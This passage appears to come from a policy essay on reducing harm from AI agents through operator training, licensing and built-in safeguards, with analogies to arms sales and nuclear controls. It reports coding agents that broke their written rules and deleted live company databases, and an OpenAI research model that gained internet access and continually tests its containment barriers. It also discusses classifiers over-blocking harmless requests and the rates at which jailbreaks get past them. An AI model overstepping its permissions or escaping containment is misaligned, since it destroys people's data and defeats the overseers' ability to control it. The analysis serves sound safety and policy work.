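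Identity checks would make it harder to rent computers under a false name and might discourage some illegal reselling. They would do little to prevent accidents, because a hobbyist who passes the check can still give an agent too much access. Hobbyists also usually rent or own far too little hardware to reach any threshold designed for training frontier models. A lower threshold would cover more of them, but providers would have to collect identity documents from a huge number of customers who had done nothing unusual.

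Cloud providers could do more good by checking their machines than by checking their customers. A company that hosts a database can see whether it has a recent backup. A company that rents out servers can scan them from outside for OpenClaw control panels, as Censys did, and unlike Censys it has the owners' email addresses. It can warn customers that anyone on the internet can reach their assistant without checking their identity or reading their conversations.

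## Does training operators reduce harm?

A warning that a control panel is open to the internet helps only if the owner understands the warning and knows how to block that access. Suppliers could teach their customers both, as arms suppliers have trained foreign crews for decades. Training is clearly not enough by itself, since the crew that shot down flight MH17 were apparently specialists. It could still make accidents rarer, but governments that pay for training seldom measure whether it does.

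### Training attached to arms sales

When a foreign government buys a weapon through the Pentagon, the offer usually includes training, spare parts and maintenance. Officials call this the total package approach. The buyer's crews may attend courses in the United States, or American instructors may go to them. Much of the instruction covers how to make the weapon work, such as how to fly an aircraft, load a missile or repair a radar.

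The US also asks buyers of military drones to train operators in safe use. The State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) announced conditions for selling the drones, and DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages government-to-government sales, wrote these into its standard terms that year. Buyers promise to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. They also promise, "as appropriate", to give their operators technical and doctrinal training "to reduce the risk of unintended injury or damage". Doctrinal training covers when and how to use a weapon, so this clause concerns the skill to use drones safely. According to the law firm Steptoe, end users must give similar assurances when a company exports the drones under a State Department licence.

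The Trump administration replaced the policy in 2018 and revised the replacement in 2020. The revised text, which appears in Airscope's *U.S. Policy on the Export of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, made it easier to sell some large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. DSCA's manual still requires the training clause that the replaced policy introduced in agreements that supply military drones under American programmes to build up partners' forces.

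The clause is weak, however, because it sets no syllabus, minimum hours or test, and the words "as appropriate" leave room to decide that little training is needed. The inspectors who count missiles once a year don't examine crews. Even good training has limits. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for hours, mistook him for a bomber and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The inquiry into the USS Vincennes had similarly blamed stress and expectation.

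### The air war in Yemen

The war in Yemen was a much larger test of whether training protects civilians. In March 2015, a coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates began bombing the Houthi movement, which had seized the capital, Sanaa. GAO's *Yemen* (2022) found that the Defense Department administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to the two countries from fiscal 2015 to 2021. Most of this was equipment and services they bought, including training.

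Some of the training covered choosing targets. In December 2016 the Obama administration held back a sale of guided munitions because of civilian deaths, and said it would focus its training of the Saudi air force on targeting. The Trump administration revived the sale in 2017. It also told Congress it planned a training programme for the Saudi air force, worth up to $750 million, that would include the law of war and how to avoid civilian casualties. American advisers gave the coalition lists of places not to bomb.

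The bombing continued to kill civilians. On 9 August 2018 a coalition aircraft hit a school bus in northern Yemen with an American-made bomb. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office, senators wrote that the strike killed 40 children and that coalition strikes had killed nearly 15,000 civilians in total. The Yemen Data Project, which records individual air raids, counted about 9,000 civilian deaths. A month after the bus strike, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified to Congress that the Saudi and Emirati governments were taking demonstrable steps to reduce harm to civilians.

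Civilian deaths from air raids fell after 2018, but the coalition was also bombing less often, so the fall doesn't show that the training worked. To use invented figures, if 5,000 raids killed 2,500 civilians in one year and 1,000 raids killed 500 in the next, deaths would fall by 80% but each raid would be as deadly on average as before. The decline also didn't last. In January 2022, when the coalition stepped up its bombing again, a strike on a detention centre in Saada killed about 90 people.

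An evaluator judging the training would need to know what each crew meant to hit, who approved the strike and whether anyone had checked the list of protected places. The US government didn't have this information. WTOP (2022) reports that US Central Command officials told GAO they did not know how American staff in the two countries could find out whether American weapons had hit anything other than legitimate military targets. GAO found that the Defense Department had reported no incidents of possible unauthorised use and that the State Department could not show it had investigated any. The State Department disputed GAO's overall conclusion and said it had supplied evidence of its oversight, but GAO did not change its view.

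Human Rights Watch (2022) notes that successive administrations had defended the arms sales by saying they were tracking civilian casualties and helping the coalition to aim better. Some American officials did work hard at this, including Larry Lewis, who advised the coalition on civilian harm for the State Department. In *Promoting Civilian Protection during Security Assistance*, Lewis (2019) later identified gaps in both American policy and the available information. If nobody could measure the effect of the help, the government had little basis for telling Congress that the help was working.

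#### Skill or will?

Training can reduce the harm that operators cause through lack of skill, but not the harm they knowingly accept. If planners hit hospitals because they can't identify them, a course and a good map should reduce the number they hit. Training won't stop the strikes if commanders already know where the hospitals are and accept the harm.

The best-known cases fit both explanations. In October 2016 the coalition bombed a funeral in Sanaa and killed about 140 people. Its own investigators said that Yemeni officers had supplied false information and that a control centre had ordered the attack without the coalition command's approval. They also said that an order not to strike the bus had arrived too late. If so, both attacks resulted from failures of organisation, like the Iranian unit's before it shot down flight PS752, and training in procedures might have helped. But the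 coalition had an interest in describing its strikes as mistakes, and it had at first called the attack on the bus legitimate.

The bombing of a hospital in Abs in August 2016, which killed 19 people, is harder to explain as a lack of technical skill. Médecins Sans Frontières, which supported the hospital, had repeatedly given the coalition the hospital's coordinates. Either the coordinates didn't reach the people who chose the target, or those people went ahead despite having them.

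The coalition also faced few consequences for killing civilians. The United States kept supplying it with arms for most of the war, and a government that faces no consequences has less reason to apply what its pilots learn. AI operators also differ in how much reason they have to apply their training. A lesson on backups may help a shop owner who has never heard of them, but it won't help a company that knows about them and considers them too expensive.

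### Licensed reactor operators

The rules for nuclear power stations are far stricter than the drone clause. In the United States, anyone who operates a commercial reactor's controls must be personally licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Candidates typically study for more than a year, pass a written exam and deal with simulated emergencies while examiners watch. The licence is for a particular plant and lasts up to six years. To keep it, operators take a simulator test every year and a written exam every two years. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to stay on active duty.

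Nuclear operators already needed licences in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, the operators concluded from one instrument that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply that would have protected the core.

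A presidential commission led by John Kemeny called the training of Three Mile Island's operators "greatly deficient". It said the training might have been adequate for running the plant in normal conditions but paid too little attention to serious accidents. The simulator on which the operators had practised could not reproduce the combination of readings they faced during the accident. The commission also criticised the control room's design, the written procedures and the regulator. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the water before they noticed the valve, but nobody had passed a clear warning about this to Three Mile Island.

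The NRC then required utilities to train operators on simulators that matched their own control rooms. Under new emergency procedures, operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first working out the cause. The utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, accredits their training programmes and passes on lessons from accidents.

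#### Did the reforms make reactors safer?

Reactor safety improved afterwards. According to industry figures, the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation in 1980, and about one at most by the mid-1990s. No other U.S. commercial reactor has had a meltdown since.

The lack of meltdowns since the accident is weaker evidence than it seems. American power reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident, out of about 5,000 to date. Even if the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a 10% chance of falling in that first tenth. Reforms also tend to follow disasters, so the "before" period in a before-and-after comparison is usually worse than normal.

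The fall in shutdowns is more convincing because shutdowns were common enough to show a trend. But better equipment and maintenance also prevent shutdowns, and owners have a strong financial reason to avoid them. In 2014 the economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse, and by some measures improved, when regulated utilities sold plants to companies that earned money only when the reactors ran. Nobody trained one group of operators in the new way and another in the old, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from training.

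The commission's account of the accident is better evidence for training than the statistics. The commission identified a specific gap in what the operators had learned, and the new simulators filled it. However, the licence covers only part of what keeps a reactor safe. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The operators all had valid licences, but the plant's managers had put off the inspection that would have found the damage.

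### What European law asks of AI operators

The European Union's AI Act includes two duties that concern operators' skills. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required organisations that supply AI or use it at work to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have enough AI literacy. This means the knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way and recognise their risks.

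An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations must still take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the requirements "softened". The new wording is easier for a small firm to comply with, but a course could count towards compliance even if half the staff failed the quiz at the end.

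Article 26 is stricter but covers fewer operators. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems for screening job applicants, assessing people's credit or keeping critical infrastructure safe. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, stop using it for as long as it seems dangerous, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The Omnibus delayed these duties.

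| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | In force, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 26: high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26: AI in certain products covered by EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even if it had been fully in force, Article 26 would not have applied to the accidents with coding agents. The Act doesn't treat managing a car rental database as high-risk, so a company like PocketOS in Europe would have had only the literacy duty. A hobbyist running OpenClaw at home would have had neither duty, because the Act excludes personal use. The Act also doesn't specify how to measure the competence of the people who oversee a system. Its requirement that these people have authority is still valuable, because a trained employee who can't stop the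 system can do little to prevent harm.

### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah has tried something more like an examination. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for a company that wants to test an AI product, if the agency in charge of the rule agrees. In October 2026 the office allowed Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments with AI. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that adult patients pay $4.99, answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces, and the AI recommends a treatment.

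The AI may choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. Software rules block some patients or pass them to a doctor, such as those who are pregnant, are under 18 or have severe acne. These "hard stops" don't depend on the AI's judgement. Doctors check the prescriptions in three stages, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) give different details.

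| Stage | Utah's AI office | Bruce | KSL, citing Nolla's medical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two doctors approve every prescription | A doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients | Doctors review before sending, first 100 patients |
| 2 | Weekly review afterwards | Review afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Review afterwards, about 500 more patients |
| 3 | Monthly audit of at least 10% | Weekly sample | Less rigorous review |

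According to the office, a company has to show that its AI and the doctors agree at least 95% of the time, and that the AI has missed no hard stops, to leave the first stage. A serious injury to a patient sends the system back to full review by doctors.

#### How much can 100 patients show?

A hundred patients are enough to reveal frequent errors but not rare ones. If the doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could, at 95% confidence, be as low as about 89%. There may be even less evidence on hard stops. If only ten of the 100 patients have a condition that should stop the AI, and it stops for all ten, it could still miss as many as 26% of such cases. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which should have caught many faults, but live patients may take worse photographs and forget to mention a medicine.

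Later audits will also miss rare errors. If 1 prescription in 200 is wrong and an auditor checks 100 of the 1,000 issued in a month, the sample has only about a 39% chance of including an error. Several months of audits would probably reveal the problem, which may be soon enough if the drug is an acne cream.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how outsiders can improve the thresholds. Doctronic's AI can renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Under the original terms, Doctronic could apply to leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 per drug. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted the board. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter,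 according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The pilot continued, but Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. The state also removed two drugs, including flecainide, a heart medicine that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office, and that Doctronic rated its AI's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. However, an outside test found weaknesses when people tried to fool the system.

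#### Who is taking the test?

The pilots test a system in use, including the AI, the software rules and the doctors, but they don't separately test the company that operates it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to have the technical expertise and resources to use the AI responsibly. It also requires the company to keep test systems separate from live ones where applicable, a precaution Replit adopted only after its agent had deleted a customer's data. But the agreement's general terms don't include an exam on these requirements.

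The agreement rates also don't measure how well the doctors catch mistakes. If doctors approved everything without looking, agreement would be 100% and the AI would appear to perform excellently. Requiring two doctors reduces this danger, but both might trust the same plausible recommendation. The office could test them by having them choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, or by slipping a few wrong prescriptions into the queue. Airport security managers similarly test screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans.

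### Can people learn to catch AI errors?

Experiments suggest that people remain easy to mislead after ordinary training. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the other doctors. The training didn't fully protect the doctors, but it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

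Experienced operators resist bad AI advice much better than beginners, but it still often misleads them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

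Training people to get results from AI may make them worse at noticing its errors. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem on which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, tended to give a convincing wrong answer. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 and about 60% of those who used it after a short introduction to writing good instructions for it. The introduction may have led them to trust the model's answers too much.

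An older experiment suggests that training works better when operators see the system fail. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues taught engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated fault finder. Students who saw the fault finder make mistakes during practice later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail. Some participants still accepted wrong diagnoses. Reactor operators train in a similar way, using simulators to practise on failures they would seldom meet in normal work.

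All these experiments concern advice that a person can accept or reject. An agent that deletes a database in nine seconds leaves no time to intervene, so its operator has to limit its access beforehand. No comparable experiment seems to have tested whether a course makes people set up agents more safely, although one would be easy to run. Researchers could give trained and untrained people the same agent and a dummy company, then compare how much of the company's data each group loses.

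### Would an operator licence work?

Most proposals to license AI would apply to developers or particular systems. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license companies that build models above a certain level of ability. An operator licence would instead require the people who use a model, or the firms they work for, to prove that they can use it safely. Voluntary certificates already exist. IAPP offers an exam in AI governance, and organisations can have auditors certify that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Both test useful knowledge or procedures, but someone could pass the IAPP exam without having stopped a misbehaving AI agent.

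A compulsory licence would need an agreed syllabus, and none exists. AI models also change far faster than reactors. A reactor operator can study one control room for years, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July 2026 and was offering the specialised GPT-6 Cyber by November. A licence for one model would soon be out of date, and the training for a general AI licence might teach operators little about how any particular model fails.

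The developers themselves don't fully understand how their models could fail. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low, but admits that the models may notice more often than it believes that they are being tested. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

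The review was brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Still, if Anthropic can't reliably tell whether its own models are misaligned, an examiner can't reasonably expect a small business to do so.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that frontier training now has no live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the barriers around that training, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. The incident shows that some of the world's most skilled operators can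 fail to contain a model, though they had the skill to notice the failure and stop work.

#### Basic practices can be taught now

OpenAI's remedies apply simple principles: limit what the model can reach, check that the limits work and be able to stop it. An ordinary operator can learn these without understanding how a model thinks, and they won't become obsolete when the next model comes out. An examiner could give candidates a dummy company and an agent, and ask them to:

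- create an access key that lets the agent read one folder and do nothing else
- find and cancel an old key that gives the agent too much power
- restore a backup kept with a different supplier
- stop the agent halfway through a task and work out from the logs what it has done

Someone who could do all four would probably have avoided the worst of the PocketOS accident, and would know not to protect an exposed OpenClaw panel with a one-letter password. The tasks don't test whether a candidate can recognise a misaligned model, but limited access would also reduce the damage such a model could do. A practical exam is better than a written one here, because Jer Crane of PocketOS and Jason Lemkin already knew that an agent shouldn't delete live data and had told their agents so.

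Passing an exam doesn't guarantee that people will apply what they know. Ian Roberts and Irene Kwan (2001) reviewed randomised trials of driver education in schools and found no evidence that it reduced crashes. It did lead teenagers to get their licences earlier, so some started driving sooner. Training AI operators could have a similar effect. If a course cuts the failure rate per task by 20% but encourages people to give their agents 30% more tasks, accidents rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

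Graduated licences have done better. Under these schemes, new drivers start with restrictions, such as a ban on driving late at night, and lose them as they gain experience. A 2011 review led by Kelly Russell found that crash rates among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% in the first year, partly because they drove less. An AI operator's licence could work similarly, and Utah's pilot programmes already do something like this for companies. A beginner's agent might work only on copies of data for the first few months, and get permission to change live records after the beginner had restored a backup and reviewed a month of logs.

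The licence could apply only where other people bear the risk. US aviation rules make a similar distinction for small drones. Commercial pilots must pass a supervised knowledge test, while hobbyists take a free online test and can correct wrong answers until they pass. For AI, the stricter test might apply to firms whose agents handle customers' money, medical records or live databases. A hosted supplier could ask for the licence before giving an agent access to any of these. Nobody could ask for a licence from a person who runs an open-weight model at home, although a client or an insurer might refuse to deal with an unlicensed firm.

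## Can safety be built in so that less depends on the operator?

Built-in safeguards can protect people who run AI models at home, even those who never take a course or an exam and don't know the safeguards exist. Airbags do this for careless drivers. The United States went much further with nuclear weapons, fitting them with coded locks because it was not sure who would control them in a crisis.

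### Locks for weapons on allied soil

By the early 1960s the US kept thousands of nuclear weapons in allied countries so that NATO could use them quickly against a Soviet invasion. American guards were supposed to control them. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, quotes an account of a visit to an airfield in Germany, where a German pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons and one 18-year-old American sentry stood guard with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot took off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

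Officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed individual might fire one. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to allies until there were plans to lock them. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, he ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although Anderson's chapter treats it as a response to that crisis.

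The lock is called a permissive action link. It prevents anyone from arming the weapon without a code held by higher authority. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated that the programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. He listed four possible aims, in order of difficulty:

- to stop a disturbed individual
- to meet the legal and political requirements for American control
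- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle
- to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force

Wiesner expected the available locks to deter troops from unauthorised use, but he did not think they could fully protect a stolen weapon until engineers found a way to make it destroy itself when someone tampered with it. He pointed out that the code could be kept at any level of command. Giving it to the American officer guarding the weapon would keep the weapon as ready for use as before but would not improve control over it.

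#### How the lock works

The designs are secret, but Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, worked out the likely principles from public documents. The lock blocks something the weapon can't work without, probably the supply of electricity to the detonators. It sits inside a tamper-resistant skin so a thief can't easily bypass it. Recent codes have six or twelve digits, and too many wrong codes disable the weapon permanently.

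The limit on wrong attempts matters as much as the length of the code. A thief who tried a four-digit code every five seconds would get through all 10,000 possibilities in about 14 hours. If the weapon disabled itself after ten wrong codes, the thief would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. With a six-digit code, the chance would be 1 in 100,000.

#### Why adoption took decades

The armed forces strongly opposed the locks. Officers resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted, and feared that a faulty lock would leave them with a useless weapon in a war. Bellovin writes that the generals came to accept the locks because they could then place small nuclear weapons near the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Even so, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and half the locks in use in 1981 were mechanical combination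 locks.

For years, the unlock code for US Minuteman missiles gave no protection. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that until 1977 it was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman, but Blair has the better evidence. He quotes a 1973 technical manual that gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else.

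Bellovin pointed out in a 2004 message to a cryptography mailing list that this code controlled the launch system and not the warhead, so it was not a permissive action link. The zeros did not surprise him, because the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction would prevent it from using its weapons.

### Accidents and bad judgement

A permissive action link stops people who have no authority to use a nuclear weapon. Separate devices protect against accidents. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a barrier that keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the weapon, and special switches that let a signal through only if it has a particular pattern. According to Bellovin, the pattern is 24 bits long, so a random signal would match it about once in 17 million tries, and a single wrong bit makes the switch lock up. The pattern isn't secret, because it only has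 to block accidental signals, such as those from lightning.

Engineers also design some essential parts to fail early in a fire, so that the weapon stops working before the protective switches fail. The department requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a serious accident.

Neither kind of protection prevents bad judgement. If the Buk launcher that shot down flight MH17 had been fitted with a coded lock, the commanders who sent it would presumably have given its crew the code. Because of this limit, the Pentagon screens people who work with nuclear weapons for competence as well as loyalty and health. At least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise the other's mistakes.

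Human checks can fail together. If five people each independently miss an error 10% of the time, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. But in 2007 a series of checks failed to reveal that six cruise missiles at Minot Air Force Base carried live nuclear warheads, and an aircraft flew them to Louisiana. *Nuclear Command and Control* attributes such failures to people relying on others and slacking off.

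Operators of AI agents need protection from the same three dangers. A password can keep strangers from giving an agent commands, and an undo button can reverse a slip, but an owner who has both can still decide to delete the wrong customer list without realizing it is the wrong one.

Agents also make it harder to tell an accident from an intentional act. Many websites make people type a database's name before deleting it. Like the pattern in a nuclear weapon, the name isn't secret, but nobody is likely to type it by accident. An agent can read the name and type it in a fraction of a second, even if no person wanted the database deleted.

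### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train models to refuse some requests, for example by rewarding them for turning down harmful ones. This gives some protection against people who openly ask for help with a crime. It protects much less against careless operators, whose requests usually look ordinary. Training also makes a model more likely to behave as intended but doesn't guarantee it. The agent at PocketOS, for example, broke its written rules.

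A classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that checks requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. If they block a request, the system may pass it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8.

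#### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" was much larger than for any of its earlier models. As a result, someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually get help only with requests in the margin, such as routine defensive work, and not real help with an attack.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A classifier with a small margin might catch 95 of them and block 1,000 harmless requests. With a larger margin, it might catch 99 and block 10,000 harmless requests. The larger margin stops four more harmful requests but also blocks 9,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if each harmful request might lead to an attack on a hospital, but not if the worst outcome were offensive text.

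After Amazon's researchers reported the technique that led to the June directive, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only that technique. If 1% of attempts got through at random, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. A supplier can also suspend an account after repeated attempts, much as a nuclear lock limits wrong codes, but a banned user may be able to open another account.

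#### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had already described the safeguards as stricter than ideal.

Independent testers found the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's safeguards lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. The effect on Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, was much smaller. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those on which the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. Its overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards affected about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the difference in pass rates is only a rough measure of the safeguards'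 effect.

Suppliers can reduce false alarms from built-in safeguards after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. The update benefited users who wanted help with lab results or symptoms, among others. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company also considers "account trust signals" when it tries to reduce false alarms, so two people might get different treatment for the same request.

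The fallback is optional for businesses that build their own software on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a blocked request comes back as a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback, and that even then it can be refused if the weaker model is overloaded. A careless operator who doesn't plan for this might have an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records.

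Users can plan for a safeguard only if they know about it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement at launch that it would use hidden safeguards against the development of competing AI models. Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user or switching to another model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hidden safeguards are harder to evade, but an honest user who triggered one by mistake would get worse results without knowing why.

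Fable 5's classifiers are mainly meant to prevent misuse. They may also stop an inexperienced person from running a dangerous security test on a live network, but they don't check whether a company has a backup before its agent deletes something.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Other safeguards protect the systems an agent can reach, whatever the model decides to do. Railway changed several of these after the PocketOS accident.

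#### Narrow permissions

An agent needs keys or tokens to use other services, and each should allow only what the task requires. The token at PocketOS allowed far more, and it was in a file the agent could read, so requiring a token did little to restrict the agent.

Railway promotes a way to connect agents without stored tokens. The owner logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can use. The agent then gets short-lived access and a fixed set of tools. This leaves fewer things the agent can wrongly change, but it can still use a permitted tool on the wrong one. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, goes too far in claiming that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

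#### Confirmation

Software can also ask a person to confirm an action that can't be undone. According to Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, the company's database tools for years offered to reset a database when its structure no longer matched the records. A developer could then erase everything by typing "y". Prisma later stopped offering resets and made the tools refuse the most destructive commands from AI agents until a person explicitly consents.

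This protection works only if the software detects that an agent is sending the command. Prisma itself thinks better warnings are not enough, and wants a system in which nobody can start the catastrophic action.

People also get used to warnings, so an operator who has approved 200 harmless steps in a morning is unlikely to study the next one closely. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, compared with 33% for Firefox users. The difference suggests that warning design matters, though the two browsers also had different users and stored past choices differently.

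Railway's "staged changes" let the operator review many steps at once. The system collects proposed changes, shows their effects, and applies nothing until someone approves. Reviewing the whole plan once is less tiring than answering 200 separate questions, and it can reveal a deletion that makes no sense in context.

#### Delayed deletion

Railway closed the gap in its undo period a week after the PocketOS accident. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, confirms that when a program deletes a storage volume, the deletion now has the same 48-hour delay as one made on Railway's website. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups.

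Railway had already been warned. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, another customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the recovery period applied only to the website. Abdelwahab's earlier article on Railway's deletion system had described code that deleted a volume immediately if certain information about the request was missing. By contrast, a nuclear weapon's safety devices are designed to keep the weapon safe when a signal is missing or faulty.

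The delay has since been useful. In August, the customer egartei5 asked Railway to stop the deletion of a live database's storage after someone accidentally deleted the service (*cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*). Railway's support bot replied that the data was intact and that the account's administrator had received a link to restore it.

The delay also causes some inconvenience, though this is minor compared with losing a company's records. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer thought the system was broken because a deleted volume remained visible. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another customer could not reinstall OpenClaw because the old volume still counted towards a storage limit.

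Abdelwahab writes that the PocketOS problem "can't happen moving forward". That may be true of the exact command involved, but delaying the deletion of a volume doesn't stop an agent from erasing the data inside it. And if an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the forty-eight-hour delay will have passed and the data will be gone.

#### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment in which an agent can use only the files, programs and network connections that someone has allowed. The agent can work on a copy of the data and even destroy it without harming the original. A person or another program then checks the result before it goes into the live system.

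PocketOS's staging environment was supposed to provide this kind of separation, but the agent found a credential that gave it access beyond that environment. A sandbox needs to exclude powerful credentials as well as live data. Skilled operators can get this wrong too, as OpenAI did before its pause in September 2026.

### Do safer defaults reduce accidents?

No published study seems to compare accident rates for agents with safer and less safe default settings. The available figures mostly measure convenience. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission requests by 84% in its staff's use of Claude Code. Fewer requests should let people pay more attention to those that remain, but the figure doesn't show that fewer files were lost.

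Railway could produce better evidence by counting how often customers cancel a deletion during the 48 hours, and comparing the rates for agents and people, or for customers who use different kinds of token. It has not published such figures.

For now, the case for these safeguards rests on how they work. Even a careless agent cannot delete a database with a token that doesn't permit deletion, and no experiment is needed to show that. It is much less certain how often operators will choose such a token, or whether they will create a more powerful one the first time the agent reports that it lacks permission.

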